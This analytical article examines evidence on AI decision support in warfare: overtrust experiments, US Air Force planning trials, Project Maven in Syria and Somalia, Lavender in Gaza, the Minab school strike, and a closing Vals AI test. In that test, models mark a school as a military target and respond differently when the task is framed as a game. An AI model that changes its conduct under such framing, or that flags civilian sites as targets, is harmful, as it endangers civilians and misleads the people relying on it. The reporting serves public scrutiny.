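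When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3% of the time. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% initially to 53.8% in these rounds, and the online participants' fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Accuracy fell about half as much across the whole mission, because the robot agreed in the other rounds and participants then almost always kept their answers.

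Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, because the robot had said it could make mistakes and then disagreed half the time. But participants had little chance of discovering that its advice was random. They never learned which answers were right, and the robot had claimed to be programmed to analyse such images. If it had been as accurate as the students, with independent errors, it would have disagreed with them in about 40% of rounds, or about five of the 12 instead of six.

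Students who reversed their answer had been less confident in it, rating their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. It can be reasonable to defer to a partner who seems competent when unsure, so the experiment is stronger evidence against giving people an unreliable system than against the way they reasoned about it.

The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants reversed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a machine that only displayed text. The chance to check the evidence may matter more. In the nine-country survey, where participants could often compare the aircraft with a guide, they changed their answers in at most about 46% of disagreements. The drone participants had only their memory of a photograph shown for less than a second.

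An older experiment by the US Army Research Laboratory, reported by the technology news site MeriTalk, tested whether people would accept good advice, which experiments with random advice can't test. In a game about whether to cooperate with other players, people went against the AI's advice in two thirds of their decisions, even when the advice was perfect. Players who knew the game well used the AI least and scored worse than novices.

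### Do labels help soldiers decide whether to shoot?

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested advice that appeared on the screen before participants decided (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, *Australian Army Journal*). In 2024 they recruited 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly half of whom had taken a course in military ethics.

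Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared carrying a gun or a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and the trainee could click the mouse to shoot. Some clips had labels that imitated object-recognition AI and could be right or wrong. The rules allowed shooting only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers counted a decision as ethically correct if it followed these rules and the laws of war, so the study did not test harder moral choices in which the law permits several options.

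Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent made no statistically significant difference. The trainees seemed to rely on what they saw for themselves. Dobos and colleagues point out that they had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led the trainees to ignore them. The warning can't be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's participants had also heard that the robot was fallible, and it still influenced them. The results may differ because the robot openly contradicted participants, while a label on a video is easy to overlook.

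The trainees could not always identify the object by eye. Assuming a standard logistic model, the published estimates imply that, in the sharper version of one set of clips, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, yet the researchers detected no benefit. In the other set of clips, trainees were right about 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

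The study gives no evidence that this kind of decision support makes ethical choices better or worse, but it is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Object labels give soldiers facts and leave the moral judgement to them, but people may react differently when a machine offers moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often doubted that the robot understood right and wrong. One participant called it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice.

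### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on planning, which involves more complicated decisions than telling friend from enemy. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings together software developers and military operators. The results come mainly from the Air Force, which wants to adopt such tools.

In DASH 2, held in 2025, AI systems recommended which weapons to use against which targets. Major General Robert Claude said that a human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. The AI was therefore about 400 times faster per plan. But Claude told reporters that not all of the AI's plans would work and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future (Breaking Defense,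 2025).

The Air Force says that the software was about as accurate as people. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an article from the service's public affairs staff, Henley reports that 70% of one system's recommendations were valid and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, an officer would still have to weed out about 90 bad plans for each problem. Software could rank the plans, but the officer would then depend on the ranking.

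In DASH 3, held in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on broader problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft after an attack on their base. According to the Air Force results in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

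This compares the best of several AI tools with typical human performance. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and in its published account it does not explain who scored them or whether the scorers knew which plans came from AI.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately given the operators tasks outside their usual training and put them under time pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and data, and people often forgot or misremembered what was in them. The company behind the best system had reorganized the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance so that its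 software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up possible courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns the final human decision. The DASH 3 figures compare people alone with AI alone, so they can't show whether people chose better plans with AI than without it. DASH 2 compared crews working with and without AI, and the organizers measured the speed, number and quality of their solutions. The Air Force reported that AI sped up decisions but published no figures for the quality of the crews' final choices. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Such a plan may save time but still lead to a poor decision if the officer misses the faulty part.

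### Fatigue, classified systems and long use

None of these experiments tested people at the end of a long shift or after several nights of poor sleep. DASH 3 put operators under pressure, but only for an hour at a time. It also used unclassified substitutes for their usual data and networks, because approval to run new software on classified systems can take months. Familiar systems might help operators notice a bad plan, but classified data might contain errors that did not appear in the AI's testing.

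Nobody in these studies used the same AI for months either. The radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots rejected its findings much less often by the second year, so a short trial would have been a poor guide to their later behaviour. Military operators could also come to trust an AI more with time, or less after it makes a bad mistake.

The surveys and simulations tested people individually, although a targeting decision usually involves several people. On the Vincennes, one man's mistaken report became more convincing as others repeated it. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams, which could also test what happens when commanders order their staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants.

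## AI-assisted target selection in Syria, Somalia and Gaza

Wrong answers in the military experiments harmed nobody. Armed forces have also used AI to help choose real targets since 2017, but they keep most of the records secret, so the public evidence comes mainly from journalists, groups that count civilian deaths, and officers who speak anonymously.

### How Project Maven works

The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in 2017. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the project first aimed to automate the analysis of drone video, because the military had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

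Maven relies on computer vision, in which software learns from many images to recognize objects such as vehicles. Palantir's platform, Maven Smart System, combines these detections with radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and text. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of *Project Maven* (2026), compares the platform to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Its map shows each object as a dot, along with the object's coordinates and whether it is friendly or hostile. The software can also suggest which weapon to use.

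A person still has to assess the target and approve the strike. Il Foglio's *Così Drew Cukor ha messo l’intelligenza artificiale al centro della macchina bellica* (2026) reports that it takes four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. An officer could spend anywhere from a few seconds to an hour on checks between two of those clicks.

Speed can matter a great deal against targets that move. In one case Manson describes, the United States told Ukraine about a suspected Russian mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later.

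### Accuracy and staffing claims

Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The comparison was for recognizing tanks, which is easier than telling an armed man from an unarmed one. The figures are more than two years old, and the models have probably improved since.

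A system that is less accurate than an analyst can still help. If the percentages are the shares of tanks that each would find, the analyst misses 16 of every 100. Maven would find about 10 of those 16 if its misses were independent of the analyst's. The real gain would be smaller, because camouflage makes a tank harder for both to see. The analyst would also have to reject Maven's false detections, and the published percentages do not show how many there are.

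Early versions of Maven were much worse. Lawfare's review of Manson's book reports that their detections were wrong more than half the time and that some special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Yet during a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft at one point reduced its model's categories to just "people" and "vehicles", while experienced screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket.

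A system's confidence score may not help an analyst decide when to trust it. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 but gave a confidence score of 90%.

The best-known claim about staffing comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's Georgetown University study, reports the corps's estimate that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting operation that needed about 2,000 in the Iraq war. Il Foglio gives the same numbers but places the reduction in the 2026 war with Iran.

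The estimate covers how much work people did, but not the share of targets that were correct. It also leaves out contractors who maintain the software and analysts elsewhere who keep the intelligence up to date. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each target gets a hundredth of the human time, so the software has to replace much of the checking as well as the searching.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that one person in the Iran war did the planning for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target.

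### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance was trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Manson's book first made Maven's role public in 2026.

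The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results, as Shabibi also reports in The Intercept's version of the article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

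If Barakat's account is true, Maven still correctly detected a vehicle. But a vehicle carrying labourers looks much the same from the air as one carrying fighters, so Maven is about equally likely to detect either. The detection alone should therefore not change the odds that the people inside are hostile. Evidence of hostility had to come from something else, such as where the vehicle was going or what its occupants did. The public accounts do not show what else the commander knew.

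Without Maven, the helicopters might not have attacked the vehicle. The same detection could have saved American lives if the men had been armed and heading for the raid. The value of the information therefore depended on whether the commander could identify the men in the time available.

Press.lv's *Проект Maven* describes a case in which the US military could not say whether AI had played a part in a strike that it later acknowledged had probably killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. He died in February 2024, during a night of 85 American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. A defence official said that AI had helped select targets for the operation.

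### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after that date. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars compiles these records from official statements, news reports, social media and released military documents. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for the deaths per 100 strikes, which are calculated from those figures.

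| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He does not claim that Maven caused the rise, and he names several other factors that contributed.

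Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

The rise from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about nine) to one in five of the later ones (about 31) is weak evidence that strikes became more dangerous. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur by chance roughly one time in four.

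The most important confounder is that the rules for strikes changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these requirements and allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes.

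The timing suggests that the rules mattered. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The number more than doubled in 2017, before Maven could have had much effect, and then rose by about a third in Maven's first full year. However, *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports that US Africa Command had already carried out another 28 strikes by March 2019. The change of rules may therefore not explain the whole increase.

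Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on an analysis of 884 American-led air operations in four countries, which also linked civilian harm to the rules for authorizing strikes. In Somalia, Shabibi's "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after Maven arrived would be fairer, though it would leave few strikes to analyse.

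Looser rules could also have hidden a benefit from Maven. If the rules raised deaths per strike by half and Maven reduced them by a fifth, deaths per strike would still have risen by 20%. But Maven could have increased total harm while making each strike safer, because one of its purposes is to find more targets. If deaths per strike had halved, 153 strikes would still have killed about 30 civilians, more than the 25 killed in the earlier 64.

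Only records of which strikes used Maven could distinguish between these possibilities, and those records remain classified. Maven's arrival at a base does not mean that crews relied on it, particularly since some early users had disconnected it.

The number of civilian deaths is also disputed. In 2020, Airwars estimated that at least 71 civilians had been killed in Somalia since 2007, but the deaths in the 2026 analysis's two periods add up to 104, so the later count must include incidents or allegations that the earlier minimum left out. Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths by 2019, and argued that the militant group al-Shabaab spread false claims and coerced local people into supporting those claims.

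Those two deaths came from a strike in April 2018, four months after Maven arrived. A military team watching live video of a pickup truck recorded each "adult male" who got in or out. The team mistook a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter for one man, according to a Pentagon inquiry described in The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023). Africa Command first announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians (The Intercept, 2019). The published findings do not mention Maven, so the error may have been purely human, and a model that could recognize only "people" and "vehicles" would not have corrected it.

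### Lavender in Gaza

Maven's computer vision finds objects, but armed forces can also use software to decide which people to treat as targets. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of such a system, called Lavender, in +972 Magazine. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The signs it used included changing phones often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

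According to these officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war that began in October 2023. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers rely on the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

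The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. Under its procedures, analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

Both accounts could be partly true, because officers under pressure might use a database as a target list despite the formal procedures. But the accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. Abraham supports the officers' version with a 2023 lecture in which the head of an AI centre in Israeli military intelligence described using machine learning to find Hamas missile commanders, though the lecture does not show how officers used Lavender after October 2023. The testimony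 of six officers is also not enough to establish how every unit worked, and officers may not have followed the procedures described in the other account.

### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were not militants, it wrongly marked 3,700. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from a sample. If officers checked 300 people, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

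As in cancer screening, a system that clears nearly all innocent people can still wrongly mark thousands. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants. If Lavender rated all of them and wrongly marked 3,700 as militants, it correctly cleared more than 99.8% of those who were not militants.

The error rate can also be higher than average among the people the system is less sure about. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 5% of them wrongly, and a looser one marks 37,000, 10% of them wrongly. The looser threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 2,700, or about 16%, are errors. Abraham's sources said commanders who wanted more targets lowered the threshold.

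Whether 90% accuracy is good enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly killing someone is k times as bad as failing to attack a militant, an officer should approve a strike only when the probability that the target is a militant exceeds k/(k + 1). At a probability of 90%, anyone who considers a wrongful killing at least nine times as bad would need more evidence, even before counting bystanders.

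### What can an officer check in 20 seconds?

In 20 seconds, an officer can read a name, look at a photograph or listen briefly to a recorded voice, which is enough to notice that a target is a woman. Abraham's sources treated a female target as an error because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks.

Checking a target's sex does little to prevent the other mistakes the sources described, such as marking a police officer, a militant's relative or a man with the same name as a militant. If one in five of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, the check would remove 740 of them and leave 2,960 men. The error rate would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

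To find out whether a phone has changed hands, an officer needs evidence from another source, such as a recent call or a report from an informant. Rereading the information that Lavender used and taking it as confirmation would be correlation neglect.

A more thorough review would take far longer. At 20 seconds per name, 100 officers could review all 37,000 names in about two hours. At an hour per name, they would need about 46 eight-hour days. An army could do this in a long war, but it would have to accept fewer targets at first or assign more analysts.

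### When the target is correct

Later reporting shows that accurate information about a target does not necessarily prevent civilian deaths. In 2025, the New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had used an AI audio tool to find the approximate location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. The airstrike that killed him in October 2023 also killed more than 125 civilians, according to Airwars. The tool helped locate Biari, but commanders still had to decide which weapons to use in a crowded neighbourhood.

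In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that a classified Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, which would mean that about 83% of the dead were civilians. The Israeli military said the figures were wrong. The civilian share would be too high if many dead fighters were missing from the database, and too low if the database listed civilians as fighters. The figures also do not show which deaths involved AI.

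In *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus argues that the biggest problem in Gaza may have been the decision to tolerate so many civilian casualties, rather than the algorithms. Abraham's sources said that, early in the war, commanders could accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. A 10% error rate means that ten of every 100 people Lavender marked were wrongly chosen. The reported limit would have allowed attacks on those 100 people to kill 1,500 to 2,000 bystanders. The actual number was probably far lower, but even perfect identification of militants would not have changed the limit.

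## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school itself was on the target list because American intelligence still classified it as part of a military base, whereas the airstrike on Ibrahim Biari in Gaza killed bystanders around a real commander.

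Other counts differ somewhat. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives at least 157 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 staff. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports three missiles instead of two.

### Published evidence and anonymous accounts

US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, carried out the strike. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered an investigation, which began in March. In June, senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the findings, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. But in mid-November a Pentagon official called it ongoing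 and declined to discuss the strike, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. The Pentagon had not published the report by then.

Most of what the public knows about the decision therefore comes from anonymous officials who took part in the investigation. The evidence about the building and the missiles is stronger.

| Date | What happened | Evidence |
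|---|---|---|
| Before the conversion | US intelligence classified the compound as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Anonymous officials; reports of a preliminary inquiry |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | The school had painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Commercial satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst recorded the changes in a separate system | Anonymous officials |
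| Before the strike | The site went into Maven and became a recommended first-day target | People involved in the investigation |
| 28 February 2026 | Tomahawk missiles hit the school | Missile fragments; anonymous officials |
| After the strike | Palantir added new checks to Maven | One anonymous person |

President Trump had suggested that Iran was responsible. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

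The anonymous officials are well placed to know what went wrong, but they chose what to reveal and may have reasons to spread the blame. People outside the government can check the satellite images but not how much Centcom's staff relied on Maven.

### How the school stayed on the list

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, had labelled the building a legitimate target when it was still part of the compound, and nobody removed the label after it became a school.

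At least one American analyst noticed the change. In 2019 the analyst noted it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the main database that planners use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times in the following years without updating the entry.

That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

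The American government therefore had accurate information about the school for almost seven years, but the people who chose the targets did not receive it, a problem that better analysts or sharper satellite images would not have solved.

Old imagery may be only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The walls and the playground were already there by then. If the reported age is right, either nobody examined the images closely or the people who did saw nothing odd. A football pitch beside a barracks would not necessarily suggest a school, since soldiers also play football.

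Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains how reviewers might have overlooked the signs of a school. New walls and a new entrance stand out when someone compares a recent image with an older one, but look like part of the compound in a single image. Public information also showed a school on the site, though a reviewer would have needed a reason to look for it.

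### Several reviewers with the same file

The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to approving and carrying out a strike. Traditionally it involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and the crews who launch the weapons. The Minab site passed through this process, so in principle several people could have stopped the strike.

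But these people do different jobs, and most of them rely on earlier work to identify the target. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base can judge whether attacking the base is lawful. A launch crew can check that the coordinates match the order. If the building is actually a school, both can do their jobs correctly without discovering the error.

Even people whose job is to check the target's identity add little if they all consult the same file. Suppose the file contains some sign of the change in half of all cases like this one, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing it. One reviewer would then catch the error in 35% of cases, and five working separately would catch it in 49.9%. More reviewers could not raise this above 50%, because in the other half of cases the file contains no sign of the change.

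If a sixth reviewer ignored the file and looked for fresh evidence, such as a new satellite image or a list of local schools, and also discovered the truth 70% of the time, the share of errors caught by the group would rise to about 85%. If the original five had each gathered their own evidence in this way, all five would have missed the error in only about one case in 400.

A reviewer's approval is evidence that a target is military only if the reviewer would have been less likely to approve it if it were a school. Reviewers who see only the old classification will approve the site whether it is a military target or a school. A commander who counts five such approvals as five separate confirmations commits correlation neglect, like the officer on the Vincennes who heard four reports of a descent that may all have come from one man.

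American targeting procedure includes an optional step, target vetting, that might have broken this pattern. In vetting, staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but public accounts do not make clear whether it used this procedure. Semafor's military experts are also unsure whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images. Reviewers normally request one only after noticing an anomaly, so they are less likely to request one for a target that looks ordinary.

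### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Investigators told Bloomberg that the demand for such an attack left less time to finalize targets.

Maven made the pace possible. Staff had previously needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which includes judging how well each one fits the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list of priorities, so a site with that label would have fitted the aims very well. Sorting targets by their labels does not reveal that a label is out of date. The faster pace may still have mattered, because a person who spends longer on an entry has more chances to notice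 something strange.

The rush is a better explanation for the failure of the final reviews than for the error in the database. The crew of the Vincennes had minutes to identify an approaching aircraft. The school had been in the same place, with a wall around it, for about nine years, and staff could have corrected the database at any time during that period.

The Pentagon also had fewer people whose job was to look for civilians. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent such mistakes. Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting the staff across several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

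Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blame both the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning and operations. A review by the teams was not required, although it had become routine in recent years.

After the cuts, reviewing the targets in a campaign of this size would take much longer. If a civilian-harm specialist spends an hour on each of 1,000 targets, a team of ten needs 12.5 eight-hour days, while one person needs 125. Specialists could skip targets far from any homes or schools, but even a tenth of the list would take one person more than two working weeks.

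Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether such a review would have saved the school. The review would have had a better chance than another reading of the target file, because these teams have to look for current information about a site to map its civilian surroundings and estimate how many civilians are present.

### What did Centcom expect from Maven?

The officials who took part in the investigation said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why.

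Palantir replied that the data in Maven, and the job of finding flaws in the intelligence, were not its responsibility. It added that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract promises.

The two accounts are compatible. Maven may have worked exactly as Palantir had agreed while officers believed that it was also checking the data for old intelligence. In that case, the company assumed that officers would do that check.

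Staff who waited for a warning that never came made something close to an omission error, like the radiologists who missed tumours that their software had not marked. Unlike the radiologists' software, however, the military system was not checking for the problem that staff missed.

Suppose 1% of the entries in a target database are out of date. If a program catches 80% of these and rarely flags a good entry, the chance that an unflagged target is out of date falls to about 0.2%. If the program does not check for old data, the chance remains 1%. An unflagged target looks the same on the screen in both cases, so an officer has to know what the program checks before treating the lack of a warning as evidence that the entry is current.

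It's also possible that Maven could have warned about old data but nobody had set it up to do so. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the use of old data was preventable because such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If Maven could do this in February, the staff's expectation was more reasonable than it looks. But a date warning might not have been enough, because images from 2019 would already have shown the changes.

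### Was it a human error or an AI error?

Semafor's sources blame people, and the evidence supports them about how the mistake began. People classified the site, failed to update the entry and kept the analyst's remarks in a separate system. None of that required AI, and planners working with paper lists would have started from the same wrong entry.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, also puts the responsibility on the command. He said that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of fighting terrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work.

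However, the people who blame humans have not shown that AI made no difference. Without Maven, Centcom might have prepared fewer targets for the first day, and the school might not have been among them. But a supposed Revolutionary Guard naval base was such an obvious target that planners might have included it even on a much shorter list. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which is more likely.

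It also does not show which software recommended the site. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not establish that this site was one of them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes preliminary findings that the school was on an AI-generated target list, but the association still calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

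Legal responsibility depends less on the answer. In September, a UN-appointed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

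The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. That response did not address the evidence about the school. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. Even if nobody intended to kill children, the military had to take feasible steps to find out who was in the building.

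### The checks added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it, including inconsistencies that people may have missed. Some Centcom staff had apparently thought Maven was already doing something close to this. A person familiar with the work said the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

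That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the checks work. The source is anonymous, and "some anomalies" could mean wrong targets or misspelled place names. Judging the checks would also require knowing how many bad targets they missed and how many good ones they flagged.

If ten of the same 1,000 targets were out of date, and the software caught eight of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 990, it would flag about 58 targets, only eight of which would be out of date. At an hour per flag, ten specialists could examine them all within a day, but a single specialist would need more than seven working days. Better software would help staff decide where to start, but they would still be needed to check the targets.

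The other two bad targets would pass without a warning. They might even be more likely to be struck than before, because officers would have a good reason to trust Maven when it flags nothing.

The range of sources the software can read probably matters more than how well it analyzes them. If the new checks cover only the official database, they will miss a note that an analyst left somewhere else. Some targeting experts told reporters that they hope for better-connected systems, and for automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps that would send any anomaly to a person. A public map would add evidence that did not come from the old military classification. Maps can be wrong, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a school label should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the target list.

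### Would today's AI have recognized the school?

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a modern AI model with recent satellite images would have caught the mistake. In tests published in November, the company, which evaluates AI models, showed models real satellite images of the Minab area and asked them to identify military targets. The images were from 2024 and 2025, long after the wall went up. Each model answered 32 times, and the researchers repeated the test after telling the models that it was a game.

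| Model | Marked the school when told the images were real | Marked the school when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Three OpenAI models | 0 of 32 each | 9, 11 and 13 of 32 |

According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school more often than any other model, and several other companies' models marked it at no more than half that rate.

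The new images alone were clearly not enough for these models. OpenAI's results look better, but its models may not have recognized a school. When the task was presented as a game, they marked the building in roughly three or four out of ten answers. Their results in the first test may reflect caution about the request, which would not help an officer find errors in a target list.

The test has important limits as a guide to Minab. Vals asked the models to find targets, whereas someone checking Maven's list would ask whether a particular building is still military. A model might do much better on that second task, especially if it had an older image for comparison or a map naming the school. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that Vals counted the school as marked whenever a model's box covered it, so a loosely drawn box around the neighbouring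 base could count. The 32 answers also all concern one place, so they cannot show how often a model would mistake other schools for military targets.

Vals tested commercial models and had no access to the versions that companies adapt for the government. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the test measured image recognition, not the model's performance or involvement in a real operation. Nothing in the test links any of the models to the February strike.

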